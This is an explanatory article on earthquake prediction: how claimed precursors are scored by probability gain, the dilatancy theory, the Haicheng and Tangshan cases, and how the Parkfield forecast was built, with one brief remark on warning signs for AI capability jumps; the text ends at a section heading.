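# Earthquake precursor claims and the Parkfield prediction experiment: a record of failed warnings and its bearing on AI

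## What an earthquake prediction is and how a claimed precursor is scored

Earthquake prediction is the attempt to state in advance when and where an earthquake will strike and how large it will be. Modern scientific work on it began a little over a century ago. Most proposed methods rely on precursors, which are changes that someone observed before an earthquake and took as a sign of it, such as bursts of small earthquakes, tilting ground, radon gas in well water, electrical and magnetic disturbances, warm patches in satellite images, and restless animals.

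*Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (Geller, Jackson and colleagues, 1997) puts the number of claimed precursor observations in the thousands, yet none has led to a working method. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, the Italian government convened ten geoscientists as the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), the Commission looked for a "diagnostic" precursor, a signal that would show with high probability when and where an earthquake will strike and how large it will be. It found none, not even at heavily instrumented Parkfield in California, where a magnitude 6 earthquake struck in 2004. An earlier international panel had invited researchers to nominate their best candidates. By 1994 it had evaluated 40, rejected 31 and put five on a preliminary list, and two of those five rested on a single instance each. *How to quantify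 earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026) reports that precursors from outside the earthquake record still lack consistent validation.

Thousands of reported precursors have yielded no usable warning. Much of the explanation is arithmetic that applies to any warning sign of a rare, abrupt event. This includes warning signs in AI, where some people expect visible trends to come before any large jump in capabilities.

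### How a fault breaks

A fault is a fracture in the Earth's crust along which two blocks of rock move past each other. The blocks move steadily far from the fault, but friction holds them in place at the fault, so the rock on either side bends. Strain measures this bending as the change in length or volume divided by the original length or volume. Stress on the fault rises until it exceeds what friction can hold, and a small patch starts to slip. The slip spreads across the fault surface, the bent rock springs back, and part of the stored energy travels outwards as seismic waves. The fault then locks and stress builds again.

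The geologist H. F. Reid developed this account, the elastic rebound theory, after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. The time between large earthquakes on the same stretch of a fault can vary a lot, because a rupture may release only part of the stress, earthquakes on neighbouring faults add or remove some, and faults form branching networks. Without these complications, a single fault would break at regular intervals, and the dates of its past earthquakes would be largely enough to predict the next one.

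Some faults also creep, meaning they slide too slowly to radiate seismic waves. Accelerating creep is one of the more physically plausible precursors, because laboratory experiments and theory both suggest that slip should concentrate on a patch of the fault and speed up before a rupture. But the patch may be too small for instruments at the surface to detect.

Seismologists measure an earthquake's size by its magnitude. The standard scale, moment magnitude, depends on the area of fault that slipped, the distance it slipped and the stiffness of the rock. The scale is logarithmic, and an increase of one unit means about 32 times as much energy.

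Earthquakes come in clusters. If one earthquake in a cluster is clearly the largest, seismologists call it the mainshock. They call the smaller ones nearby foreshocks if they came before it and aftershocks if they came after. Seismologists can assign these labels only in hindsight. If a magnitude 4 earthquake on Monday is followed by a magnitude 6 on Wednesday, the first becomes a foreshock, but nobody has found a feature of the first earthquake that would identify it as a foreshock on Monday.

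Two statistical laws describe the pattern. The Gutenberg–Richter law gives the number $N$ of earthquakes in a region above magnitude $M$:

$$\log_{10} N = a - bM$$

Here $a$ sets the overall level of activity, and $b$, the b-value, is usually close to 1. With $b = 1$, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit increase in magnitude, so a region has about 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for each one of magnitude 6.

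Omori's law gives the rate of aftershocks at time $t$ after a mainshock:

$$n(t) = \frac{K}{(t + c)^p}$$

$K$ grows with the size of the mainshock, $c$ is a short delay and $p$ is close to 1. The tenth day has roughly a tenth as many aftershocks as the first.

The distribution of earthquake sizes led Geller and colleagues to doubt that large earthquakes can be predicted. To be predictable, they argued, large earthquakes would have to be unusual events that arise from specific physical states. But the same smooth curve covers nearly the whole range of sizes, as one would expect if a large earthquake is simply a small one that failed to stop. Its eventual size would then depend on fine details of stress and rock across a large volume, which no one can measure. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't show that earthquakes are wholly unpredictable. As Zhuang and Sornette recount, the seismologist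 Max Wyss objected in 1997 that the process could still have some measurable predictability even if individual earthquakes can't be predicted. Omori's law is an example, because it implies that a city that has just had a large earthquake can expect more shaking this week than next.

### Prediction, forecast and early warning

The Commission strictly distinguishes predictions from forecasts. A prediction is a claim that an earthquake in a given magnitude range will occur in a given area and period, while a forecast gives the probability of such an earthquake. The official long-term forecast for Italy, for instance, implied about a 15% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake somewhere in the country in the following year.

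One event can refute a prediction, but a forecast takes longer to judge. If a forecaster gives a 15% chance of an earthquake in a given year, both a quiet year and a year with an earthquake are compatible with the forecast. We can test the forecaster by checking whether, over many forecasts, events given a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time.

In either case, a prediction must do more than come true. A prediction that Italy will have an earthquake above magnitude 4 next year is almost sure to come true, but it tells us nothing that the country's earthquake catalogue didn't already. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency responsible for earthquake monitoring, gives a similar example in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities, and earthquake prediction?*, of a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States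 within 30 days. Such statements are so general that some earthquake will always fit.

Early warning differs from both because it starts after the rupture has begun, though people often confuse it with prediction. Seismometers near the source detect the first waves, computers estimate the earthquake's location and size, and an alert goes out at close to the speed of light, much faster than the damaging waves travel. The American system, ShakeAlert, gives from a few seconds to more than a minute of notice, according to the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb. That is enough time to slow a train or get under a table.

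The USGS's *Can you predict earthquakes?* states that neither the agency nor any other scientists have ever predicted a major earthquake, and that the agency does not expect to know how in the foreseeable future. The main dispute over that record concerns the 1975 earthquake in Haicheng, China. USGS scientists can, however, calculate the probability of a significant earthquake in an area over a number of years.

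### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a researcher raises an alarm whenever a proposed signal appears. An alarm is a hit if an earthquake follows within the stated limits and a false alarm if none does. An earthquake without an alarm is a miss. The fourth outcome, no alarm and no earthquake, is by far the most common and is easily overlooked.

The obvious score is the hit rate, $H$, the share of earthquakes that came during an alarm. On its own it is worthless, since a researcher who leaves the alarm on permanently will score 100%. Alarms at random moments covering a tenth of the time will catch about a tenth of the earthquakes by luck. A fair score therefore has to take account of $\tau$, the share of time under alarm. *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity* uses the standard ratio, the probability gain:

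$$G = \frac{H}{\tau}$$

Random guessing achieves a gain of 1. Researchers often show the same trade-off on a Molchan diagram, which plots the share of earthquakes missed against the share of time under alarm as the threshold for raising an alarm varies. As *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) explains, random guessing traces a straight diagonal line. Methods that do better than guessing fall below that line.

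The gain $G$ also shows people who hear an alarm how much more likely than usual an earthquake is. Suppose a long record has $N$ earthquakes in $W$ short windows. The base rate, which is the chance of an earthquake in a window picked at random, is $N/W$. The alarms cover $\tau W$ windows and catch $HN$ earthquakes, so the chance that a window under alarm contains an earthquake is $HN/(\tau W)$, which is the base rate multiplied by $G$. *Earthquake forecasting* (2013) gives an equivalent formula.

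For example, a fault might produce a magnitude 6 earthquake every 20 years on average, and a signal might appear before half of these earthquakes and on 1% of ordinary days. The gain is 0.5 divided by 0.01, or 50, and a signal with that gain would be a major discovery by the standards of the field.

Suppose an observatory checks for the signal every three days and each time predicts whether an earthquake will occur before the next check. Over forty years, it would make 4,870 checks, and an average of two earthquakes would occur.

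| Over 40 years | Earthquake within three days | No earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 1 (hit) | 49 (false alarms) |
| Signal absent | 1 (miss) | 4,819 |

The base rate is two in 4,870, or about 0.04%. When the signal is present, the chance is one in 50, or 2%. That is about fifty times higher, but there is still a 98% chance that no earthquake follows. A town that evacuated at every alarm would do so about every ten months for forty years, and one of the two earthquakes would still strike without an alarm.

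Improving the hit rate barely helps. If the signal preceded every earthquake instead of half of them, the probability after an alarm would rise only to about 4%. False alarms keep the probability low because ordinary days outnumber the days before earthquakes by thousands to one. For an alarm to be right half the time, with the hit rate still at one half, the signal could appear falsely only about once in 40 years, which corresponds to a gain of around 1,200.

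The Commission notes that short-term forecasting methods based on recent earthquakes can reach nominal gains of 100 to 1,000, but the probability of a destructive earthquake still typically stays below 1% per day. It also points out that turning such a forecast into a prediction, by raising an alarm when the probability passes some threshold, makes matters worse. When the probability is always low, any threshold produces either many false alarms or many misses, and the yes-or-no answer discards information in the probability.

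A 2% chance can still justify some precautions. In the simplest model, a protective measure is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of the event. At 2%, it must cost less than a fiftieth of that loss. Putting emergency services on alert might meet this test, but a mass evacuation probably would not, especially once officials account for the credibility they lose with each false alarm.

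One reason to treat published gains with care is that they can rest on very few earthquakes. *ANADEF* (2026), which proposes its own alarm method, warns that the gain can become very large when the share of time under alarm is tiny and the earthquakes are few. If a method is on alarm for 0.1% of the time and catches one earthquake out of 20, its gain is 50, the same as in the example above, but it rests on a single event. A method with no skill would catch at least one of the 20 by luck about 2% of the time, so about one in fifty such methods would have a record at least this good.

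The other reason is the choice of base rate. Omori's law shows that earthquakes cluster in time. Because of this clustering alone, a rule that raises an alarm for a week after every noticeable earthquake will easily beat random guessing. (The USGS puts the chance that any given earthquake will be followed by a larger one nearby within a week at about 5%.) A candidate precursor has to do better than that rule. Zhuang and Sornette note that researchers now commonly use models of earthquake clustering, which build on the two laws above, as the standard to beat.

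### Evidence from before and after the event

Geller and colleagues observed that researchers had generally claimed their precursors only after the earthquake occurred. A researcher who searches backwards from a known earthquake sees only the left-hand column of the table. The search may find hits, and an honest researcher will report misses too, but the false alarms are in the right-hand column, among thousands of ordinary days that nobody examined. Without the false alarms, we can't calculate $\tau$, and therefore can't calculate the gain.

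Reports of radon changes have been matched to earthquakes within very wide limits. The Commission, drawing on a compilation by Cicerone and colleagues (2009), lists 125 reported changes in radon emission in connection with 86 earthquakes. The changes occurred hours to months before the earthquakes and up to about 1,000 kilometres away, and the earthquakes ranged from magnitude 1.5 or less to 7.9. Even with these limits, only about a tenth of all radon anomalies on record came before earthquakes.

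Loose limits are the second weakness of a backward search. A researcher might examine daily readings from 20 instruments near a fault for the 30 days before an earthquake, 600 readings in all. If each instrument gives an odd reading on 1% of days for reasons unrelated to earthquakes, and the odd readings are independent, the chance of finding at least one "precursor" is 99.8%. Real anomalies tend to come in runs, which would lower the figure somewhat. The "precursor" found before the next earthquake will probably involve a different instrument and a different delay. This fits the literature rather well. Geller and colleagues complained that the alleged precursors varied greatly from one earthquake to the next, that nobody had an objective definition of an anomaly, and that each new claim came with new conditions.

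Some backward-looking studies now acknowledge this. *The 2016 Mw 7.0 Kumamoto Earthquake Sequence, Japan revisited* (2026) reports changes in the b-value and two other measures of seismicity around the Kumamoto earthquake. It also states that the researchers already knew where, when and how large the earthquake was when they identified the anomalies, and that a study of this kind cannot establish an ability to forecast.

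The remedy is a prospective test. Before the earthquakes occur, researchers must write down what counts as the signal, the threshold for an alarm, the area, the period, the range of magnitudes and the catalogue that will be used to settle disputes. False alarms then count, and nobody can widen the limits afterwards. Jordan (2006), in *Earthquake Predictability, Brick by Brick*, argued that only prospective tests are adequate and that the field was poorly equipped to run them. Papers seldom contained enough detail for an outsider to repeat a prediction, and the predictions kept changing because researchers kept adjusting their methods.

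Jordan, who later chaired the Commission, proposed a shared testing facility, which now exists as the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). Researchers submit a fully documented model, preferably as computer code. They may not change it once the experiment begins, and other people run the statistical tests.

Researchers still need past data to tune a method, and a method that fails on old earthquakes is hardly worth testing on new ones. They can also tune on one part of the record and test on another. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) makes progress conditional on researchers choosing their thresholds before the evaluation and measuring performance on independent data. Testing on a separate part of the record is better than a plain backward search, but the people tuning the method usually know which earthquakes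 are in that part, and it is hard to be sure that this knowledge did not influence the tuning.

The main drawback of a prospective test is the wait. On a fault with a magnitude 6 earthquake every 20 years, collecting ten takes two centuries. Researchers can pool many faults, or they can lower the threshold to magnitude 5, which by the Gutenberg–Richter law should bring ten target earthquakes in about 20 years. Either choice assumes that the signal works the same way on other faults or before smaller earthquakes, which may be false. The alternative is to pick a place where the next large earthquake looks due, surround it with instruments and wait, as the USGS did at Parkfield.

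## The 1960s to 1976: rock dilatancy, Haicheng and Tangshan

In the early 1970s, a decade before the USGS began the Parkfield experiment, many seismologists expected to have a working method of prediction within about ten years, for three reasons. Geologists had recently accepted plate tectonics, which explained why most large earthquakes strike where they do. Soviet researchers were reporting that seismic waves changed speed before earthquakes. And in 1973 Christopher Scholz, Lynn Sykes and Yash Aggarwal, at Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty observatory, published a theory that explained those changes and most other claimed precursors. That October The Spectator (1973) reported that the journal Nature had called for urgent discussion of the social consequences and for a United Nations agency to handle earthquake defence.

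### Cracks, water and wave speeds

The theory, dilatancy–diffusion, starts from a laboratory observation. A piece of crystalline rock under enough pressure begins to swell before it breaks, because small cracks open throughout it. This swelling is dilatancy. Main, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The dilatancy-diffusion hypothesis and earthquake predictability*, put its onset at around half the rock's breaking strength or above. Scholz and colleagues supposed that the same thing happens in the crust around a fault that is close to failure, where water fills the pores of the rock:

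1. Stress rises until new cracks open around the fault.
2. The cracks open faster than water can seep into them, so the water pressure in the rock drops.
3. Seismic waves crossing the region change speed. P waves, which arrive first, travel by compressing the rock. Rock with partly empty cracks compresses easily, so P waves slow down. S waves, which shear the rock sideways, slow much less. The ratio of the two speeds, $V_p/V_s$, falls from its usual value of about 1.7.
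4. The drop in water pressure temporarily strengthens the fault and delays the earthquake.
5. Water flows in from the surrounding rock. The ratio returns to normal, the pressure recovers, and the fault weakens and breaks.

The fourth and fifth steps follow from the usual formula for friction on a wet fault:

$$\tau = \mu(\sigma - p)$$

Here $\tau$ is the shear stress the fault can bear, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, $\sigma$ is the stress pressing the two sides together and $p$ is the water pressure. When $p$ falls, the fault can bear more shear stress. When the water comes back, the fault loses that extra strength, and by then plate movement has loaded it further.

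The attraction for anyone hoping to predict earthquakes was that the length of the anomaly would give the magnitude. Water takes a time $T$ to diffuse into a zone of width $L$, where

$$T \approx \frac{L^2}{D}$$

and $D$ measures how easily water moves through the rock. If a larger earthquake needs a larger zone of cracked rock, it also needs a longer wait. One extra unit of magnitude goes with a rupture roughly three times as long, so $T$ should grow about tenfold. If a magnitude 4 earthquake gave ten days' notice, a magnitude 5 would give about three months, a magnitude 6 nearly three years and a magnitude 7 more than a quarter of a century. The precursor durations then in the literature did seem to grow with magnitude. A seismologist could therefore hope to read the place of a coming earthquake from where the ratio had dropped, its size from how long the ratio stayed low, and its time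 from the recovery.

The same cracks could also explain why the ground lifts and tilts, why radon enters well water (from freshly exposed rock), and why the rock's electrical resistance, the number of small earthquakes and their b-value change. Scholz and colleagues wrote that precursors occur before "many, and perhaps all" earthquakes, and that prediction looked "deterministic rather than probabilistic". Kisslinger (1974), in *Earthquake prediction*, shared some of the hope but warned that individual earthquakes would be very hard to predict even if the process were completely understood, because nobody knows the starting conditions or the properties of the rock precisely enough.

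*Two models for earthquake forerunners*, a joint American and Soviet paper from 1975, compares the American explanation with a competing Soviet one. In the Soviet model, cracks also grow, but no water needs to flow. The wave speeds recover because many of the cracks close again as the stress falls. Since two quite different mechanisms could produce the same observations, these were weak evidence for either.

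### Garm, Blue Mountain Lake and the quarry blasts

The evidence on wave speeds came first from Garm, an earthquake-prone district of Soviet Tajikistan. Seismologists there reported during the 1960s that $V_p/V_s$ fell, stayed low for a while and returned to normal shortly before an earthquake. The Lamont group found similar dips in recordings of a swarm of small earthquakes at Blue Mountain Lake in New York State. In the summer of 1973, when the area was active again, Aggarwal saw the ratio fall and told colleagues at the start of August to expect an earthquake of magnitude 2.5 to 3 within days. An earthquake of about magnitude 2.6 occurred two days later.

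The prediction was informal, and the earthquake was barely large enough for people nearby to feel. The earthquake also came during a period of frequent small earthquakes, when another was likely anyway. Still, the prediction was made in advance, and it encouraged people.

The measurement is delicate. At a station 20 kilometres from an earthquake, P waves arrive after about 3.3 seconds and S waves after about 5.8. If P waves slowed by 10% along the whole path, they would arrive less than 0.4 seconds late. The S wave arrives while the ground is still shaking from the P wave, so an analyst can easily misjudge its start by a tenth of a second or more. The analyst also has to estimate where and when the earthquake began, and if successive earthquakes start in slightly different places, the ratio can shift without any change in the rock.

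Quarry blasts avoid most of these difficulties, because researchers know the place and time of each explosion and the waves follow the same path every time. In central California, Thomas McEvilly and Lane Johnson of the University of California, Berkeley, timed the waves from blasts over a period that included several moderate earthquakes. They found none of the changes the theory required. By about 1980, reports of large velocity changes had nearly stopped.

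Scholz (1997), in *What Ever Happened to Earthquake Prediction?*, complained that the Californian tests were rather half-hearted, dealt only with earthquakes of around magnitude 5, and were too inconclusive to rule out the theory. He added that hardly anyone had seriously investigated it since. His objection has some merit, because waves that miss the cracked zone will not reveal it, and the zone around a magnitude 5 earthquake might be only a few kilometres across. But the observations in favour of the theory included earthquakes of magnitude 2 and 3, which have much smaller zones, and it's hard to see why these should count as evidence if a magnitude 5 earthquake is too small to test the theory.

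Some of the original evidence also looks weaker on inspection. The 1973 paper included a graph in which the rate of small earthquakes fell and then recovered before a magnitude 3 event, as the theory predicts. Main and colleagues compared it with a random series averaging 50 earthquakes a day, counted in 12-hour intervals. These counts average 25 with a standard deviation of 5, so dips of 20% or more are common, and the series contained one that looked much like the published example. Anyone free to choose which magnitude 3 earthquake to examine, and when the graph should start and end, could probably find a similar example.

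The laboratory finding that stressed rock dilates has held up well, but Main and colleagues attribute the theory's failure to applying results from rock samples to faults. Laboratories usually break intact rock, whereas most earthquakes happen on faults that have broken many times before and may slip at stresses too low to open many new cracks. Laboratory tests also deform rock about ten billion times faster than the movement of the continents does. In one set of experiments on sandstone, slowing the deformation a thousandfold cut the warning time from a few minutes to a few tens of seconds, whereas predicting earthquakes years ahead would require the warning time to lengthen. By 2012 nobody had reproduced the theory's final step, in which water flows back in and triggers the failure, even in the laboratory.

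Evidence also counts against the assumed link between the size of the cracked zone and the size of the earthquake. Satellite and strainmeter data showed that any zone of unusual deformation before the magnitude 6.3 earthquake at L'Aquila in 2009 was less than 5 kilometres across, while the rupture was 10 to 20 kilometres long. The patch where slip began was probably no more than 100 metres across. If large earthquakes start from patches that small, there is no particular reason why a longer anomaly should mean a larger earthquake.

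### Two Californian warnings

In April 1976 James Whitcomb, a seismologist at the California Institute of Technology, announced that P waves had slowed in an area near Los Angeles and that, if the theory was right, an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6.5 should follow within a year. Whitcomb fairly described this as a test of a hypothesis, because it specified an area, a magnitude range and a deadline. No such earthquake occurred. One failure can't show that a method has no skill, since even a useful method will sometimes fail, but the theory's supporters had no comparable success with a damaging earthquake.

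Also in 1976, the USGS reported that a large area around Palmdale, on the San Andreas fault north of Los Angeles, had risen by tens of centimetres since about 1960. This "Palmdale bulge" alarmed people because rising ground was one of the expected effects of dilatancy.

The evidence for the uplift came from levelling, in which surveyors place a small telescope between two upright rulers, read off the difference in height, move on, and add up thousands of such differences. The ground climbs about 800 metres between the coast and Palmdale. Over that climb, a ruler whose markings are wrong by one part in 10,000 will produce a false change of 8 centimetres, and warm air near the ground bends the line of sight, which adds further errors on slopes. Critics argued that such errors explained most or all of the uplift, but Robert Castle, the USGS geologist who led the original study, continued to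 defend it. Truthout's *I See a Quake in Your Future. Sometime*, a review of a history of earthquake prediction by the USGS seismologist Susan Hough, treats the uplift as simply a measurement error. No great earthquake followed at Palmdale.

### Haicheng, February 1975

By then China had announced a success that seemed to outweigh these doubts. Its prediction programme began after an earthquake at Xingtai in 1966 killed more than 8,000 people. According to *Collective Monitoring, Collective Defense* (Fan, 2012), most Chinese scientists thought they could not predict earthquakes, but two eminent ones, the geologist Li Siguang and the geophysicist Weng Wenbo, argued for prediction and persuaded the government. There was also a practical case for it, because most Chinese houses could not withstand a strong earthquake and rebuilding them would have taken too long and cost too much.

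By the mid-1970s China had about 250 seismological stations, up from a handful, and tens of thousands of volunteers who read home-made meters, checked wells and watched animals. Its seismologists looked for anything that seemed to accompany earthquakes and left the explanation for later.

Robin Adams, a New Zealand seismologist, toured the Haicheng area seven and a half months after the earthquake. Adams, in *The Haicheng, China, Earthquake of 4 February, 1975*, gives the sequence of events as Chinese scientists and officials described it:

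| Date | Signals | Warning or response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Ground near Yingkou tilts and sinks | National bureau expects about magnitude 6 in southern Liaoning province in 1974 or 1975 |
| 20 December | Well levels change | Officials warn of up to magnitude 5; a magnitude 4.8 follows two days later |
| Late December | Tilt and other anomalies continue | People in the Yingkou area leave their houses for two days; no earthquake follows |
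| January 1975 | Observers report more anomalies | Authorities warn much of southern Liaoning of a large earthquake, exact place unknown |
| 1–3 February | Small earthquakes begin near Yingkou's seismograph station and multiply | Seismologists warn provincial leaders |
| 4 February, 7:51 a.m. | Magnitude 4.7 earthquake | |
| 4 February, 2 p.m. | Small earthquakes have become less frequent | General warning to Yingkou and Haicheng counties to expect an earthquake within two days |
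| 4 February, 7:36 p.m. | Magnitude 7.3 mainshock | |

The February earthquakes were striking because they all came from roughly the same distance, about 20 kilometres from the Yingkou station, where it had apparently never recorded an earthquake before. The delay between P and S waves grows with distance, and at Yingkou it was about 2.5 seconds for all of them, to within a few tenths of a second. Jones, Wang and colleagues (1982) later confirmed in *The foreshock sequence of the February 4, 1975, Haicheng earthquake* that they formed a tight cluster, which lengthened with time.

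Later accounts cast doubt on the other signals. Beijing Review (2013) cites an expert's view that the ground-deformation readings behind the prediction were within the margin of error. Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction* attributes some of the other anomalies to irrigation. Reports of odd behavior in wells and animals are also very hard to interpret when so many people are looking for it. Adams counted about 10,000 part-time observers in Liaoning. If each saw something strange once every three years, the province would receive about nine reports a day even when no earthquake was coming.

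In 2006 Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada and colleagues, who had gone through the records and interviewed witnesses, described events much messier than the single prediction and orderly evacuation the Chinese announcement had suggested. *This Day in History*, from the magazine That's, quotes their finding that there was no official short-term prediction, although individual scientists made their own, and that the foreshocks alone prompted the final decisions to warn and evacuate.

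Those decisions were mostly local. Yingkou County, next to Haicheng, ordered its residents to evacuate on the day of the earthquake. The head of its earthquake office, a former army officer named Cao Xianqing, had been convinced for weeks that a large earthquake was coming and had already organised rescue teams, winter clothing and 25 tonnes of baked food. After the strong foreshock that morning, some officials elsewhere in the region also ordered evacuations, and many people left their homes without being told to. In one Yingkou village, a projectionist showed films outdoors to keep people out of their houses. The evacuation area did not include Anshan, an industrial city of about a million people 50 kilometres north of the epicentre.

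A seismologist could not reuse Cao's reasons for the warning. According to Nautilus' *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors*, Cao later admitted basing it partly on the foreshocks but mostly on an old book, which said that heavy autumn rains would "surely be followed" by a winter earthquake.

Wang and colleagues put the death toll at 2,041. *Earthshaking Events*, from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, gives 1,328, probably because it leaves out people who died from fires and cold in the following days. Either number is low for a region of about a million people. USGS's *Earthquake research china* suggests that 100,000 casualties might ordinarily have been expected, but that figure is a poor guide to how many people the evacuations saved. Many houses had wooden frames and stood up to the shaking fairly well. The most dangerous buildings were newer schools, offices and shops of brick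 and unreinforced concrete, and these were mostly empty at half past seven in the evening. The evacuations surely saved many lives, probably thousands, but nobody can cleanly separate their effect from the effects of the time of day and the types of building.

### Tangshan, July 1976

At 3:42 a.m. on 28 July 1976, an earthquake of about magnitude 7.8 destroyed the city of Tangshan, about 400 kilometres from Haicheng. An unrecognised fault ran directly beneath the city, and most people were asleep indoors. The official death toll was about 242,000, and Taipei Times (2006) mentions estimates as high as 650,000. The government had issued no warning. The earthquake had no foreshocks, the only signal that had clearly mattered at Haicheng.

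Some people have since claimed that officials ignored good predictions. According to the Taipei Times, a seismologist named Huang submitted a written prediction on 14 July of an earthquake of magnitude 5 or above between 15 July and 5 August. The Tangshan earthquake fell within those dates, but a prediction of magnitude 5 or above is much easier to fulfil than a warning of a disaster this size. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above are about 600 times as common as those of 7.8 and above. The account also comes from interviews for a book about the missed warnings. To judge Huang's prediction, one would need to know the area it covered and how many other written predictions the authorities received that year.

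Stories about animals show the problem more clearly. In one that Fan retells from a 1977 Chinese book, three mules refused to enter their stable on the evening before the earthquake. They refused again the next evening, a worker shouted that an earthquake was coming, and a magnitude 7.1 earthquake soon struck. By then the city had been in ruins for more than 14 hours, and aftershocks were shaking the whole district. Anyone who predicted another earthquake that evening would have been right, regardless of how the mules behaved.

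*Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (2020) makes a more serious case that the two earthquakes had a common signal. It pools many kinds of measurement, including levelling, radon, well levels and the Earth's magnetic field, and finds that the number of anomalies accelerated before both. Scattered signals that mean little separately might mean something together. But the data are incomplete, and the people who analysed them knew when the earthquakes happened. The count also depends on how hard observers look, and Adams describes observers in Liaoning becoming more vigilant as the winter went on. A convincing test would count anomalies the same way in Chinese provinces and years that had no large earthquake.

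### How much of Haicheng was prediction?

Wang and colleagues documented the confusion at Haicheng in detail but still considered the prediction legitimate, calling it "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgment, and good luck". The geology blog Highly Allochthonous (2006) quotes Susan Hough as describing Haicheng as the first and so far only time anyone had predicted a large earthquake. There is a decent argument that Haicheng was predicted. The national bureau named the right part of the province and the right two-year period, though its magnitude estimate of 6 was too low. On the last day, officials told people in the right counties to leave their houses, and a destructive earthquake came within hours.

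Scholz was sceptical of the Haicheng prediction. He wrote that an American team that visited in 1976 concluded that an unusually strong foreshock sequence had coincided with widespread public hysteria, which the Cultural Revolution's faith in mass science had encouraged. Whatever its merits, the prediction gave Western scientists no method they could use.

The arithmetic supports Scholz on method. The USGS puts the chance that an earthquake will be followed by a larger one within a week at 5%. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, the chance that a magnitude 4.7 earthquake will be followed in that time by one of magnitude 6 or above is then about one in 400, and for magnitude 7 or above it is about one in 4,000. The Haicheng sequence was more alarming than a typical magnitude 4.7, with dozens of earthquakes in a spot that had been quiet, so the true chance was presumably higher. But even if it was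 ten times higher, an official who ordered an evacuation after every such sequence would nearly always be wrong, and would still give no warning of an earthquake like Tangshan.

The record of the whole Chinese programme is also incomplete, which makes the programme look more successful than it was. At least one false alarm, in December 1974, led people in the same area to leave their houses. A second prediction, of a magnitude 5 earthquake by 5 January, kept 600 oil workers away from their jobs, but the earthquake did not happen. Seismologists from across China met every year in Beijing and often issued predictions at the end of the meeting. Without a count of all those warnings, nobody can calculate the programme's probability gain.

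It seems fair to say that some people in Liaoning predicted the Haicheng earthquake, in the ordinary sense that they expected it and acted in time. It is much harder to credit the programme with an ability to predict earthquakes. A second success would have been evidence of that ability, and the next major test was the Tangshan earthquake.

The United States funded prediction research anyway. In 1976 the US National Research Council concluded that prediction might be possible within ten years in well-instrumented areas, and the next year Congress created a national earthquake programme (Johnson 2012, *Earthquake prediction*). Johnson says up to half of the $30 million budget went to prediction, while Scholz says prediction never received more than a fifth of the part that the USGS ran. John Filson, who headed the agency's earthquake studies at the time, remembered researchers telephoning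 him at dinner to report a big signal and insist that he do something about it. Two or three days later, with no earthquake, the signal might turn out to have come from a burnt-out capacitor. Over the following years nearly all American work on prediction moved to a stretch of the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, where earthquakes seemed to recur at regular intervals.

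## 1979 to 1985: how the Parkfield forecast was made

Parkfield is a small ranching town on the San Andreas fault, about halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. The fault creeps northwest of the town, and no magnitude 6 earthquake is known there. The fault to the southeast is locked and seems to move only in great earthquakes, most recently the Fort Tejon earthquake of 1857. The stretch in between, about 25 kilometres long, broke in a magnitude 6 earthquake in 1966 and apparently several times before that. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (August 1985), the USGS seismologists Bakun and Lindh predicted that it would do so again before 1993. They argued that much the same earthquake recurred there about every 22 years. They had good evidence that the earthquakes, at least the recent ones, were alike, but much weaker evidence for the timing.

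### The same earthquake, again and again

Earthquakes had struck near Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The last two were the most alike. Bakun and McEvilly (1979) compared records of both sequences from four stations 180 to 260 kilometres away. At one station, the two mainshocks produced similar ground motion for ten seconds. Waves that start in different places cross different rock and arrive with different shapes, so the similarity implied that both ruptures had started at nearly the same point.

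The 1934 and 1966 mainshocks each followed a magnitude 5.1 foreshock, by 17 minutes 25 seconds in 1934 and 17 minutes 17 seconds in 1966. The similarity is striking and may not be a coincidence. But the 1934 sequence also included nearly three days of earlier foreshocks, and the 1966 sequence had nothing comparable. Nobody reported feeling a foreshock before the 1881, 1901 or 1922 earthquakes, and the Berkeley records from 1922 show none, although a magnitude 4.5 foreshock would probably have been noticeable.

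Bakun and Lindh called these characteristic earthquakes, meaning repeats with the same location, magnitude, rupture length and type of movement. The evidence is weaker for the earlier ones. Records from distant seismographs suggest that the 1922, 1934 and 1966 earthquakes were equal in size to within 10 or 20%, but they place the start of the 1922 rupture only within an 18-kilometre stretch. No seismograms locate the 1881 and 1901 earthquakes, which are included because of where people felt strong shaking and, for 1901, because of reports of ground cracks in some of the same places. There was probably no separate Parkfield earthquake of the usual kind in 1857. Two foreshocks of the great Fort Tejon earthquake, each of about magnitude 6, probably occurred nearby that year, and the great earthquake may also have started there.

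The fault's shape also gave a physical reason to expect repeats. At the surface, the fault bends by 5 degrees at the northwest end of the 1966 rupture and steps sideways by a kilometre near the southeast end. If these features act as barriers, every rupture should start and stop in the same places. This idea has not held up well. Roeloffs and Langbein, in *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California*, review later studies that located small earthquakes more precisely and found neither the bend nor the step at the depths where earthquakes occur. Survey measurements also suggest that slip extended about 10 kilometres beyond the step in 1966 but stopped short of it in 1934, although some of the extra slip may have come after the 1966 earthquake.

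Two reports from 1966 also raised hopes of a short-term warning. Twelve days before the earthquake, visiting Japanese seismologists noticed fresh cracks along the fault. Nine hours before it, an irrigation pipe that crossed the fault broke. Both could mean the fault had begun to creep. Bakun and Lindh called this interpretation optimistic, and noted in an earlier draft of their paper that cracks tend to appear in the valley every spring as the clay soil dries out. Nobody knows how much of the pipe's displacement happened in the days before the earthquake and how much had built up over years.

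### A stress model with room for one exception

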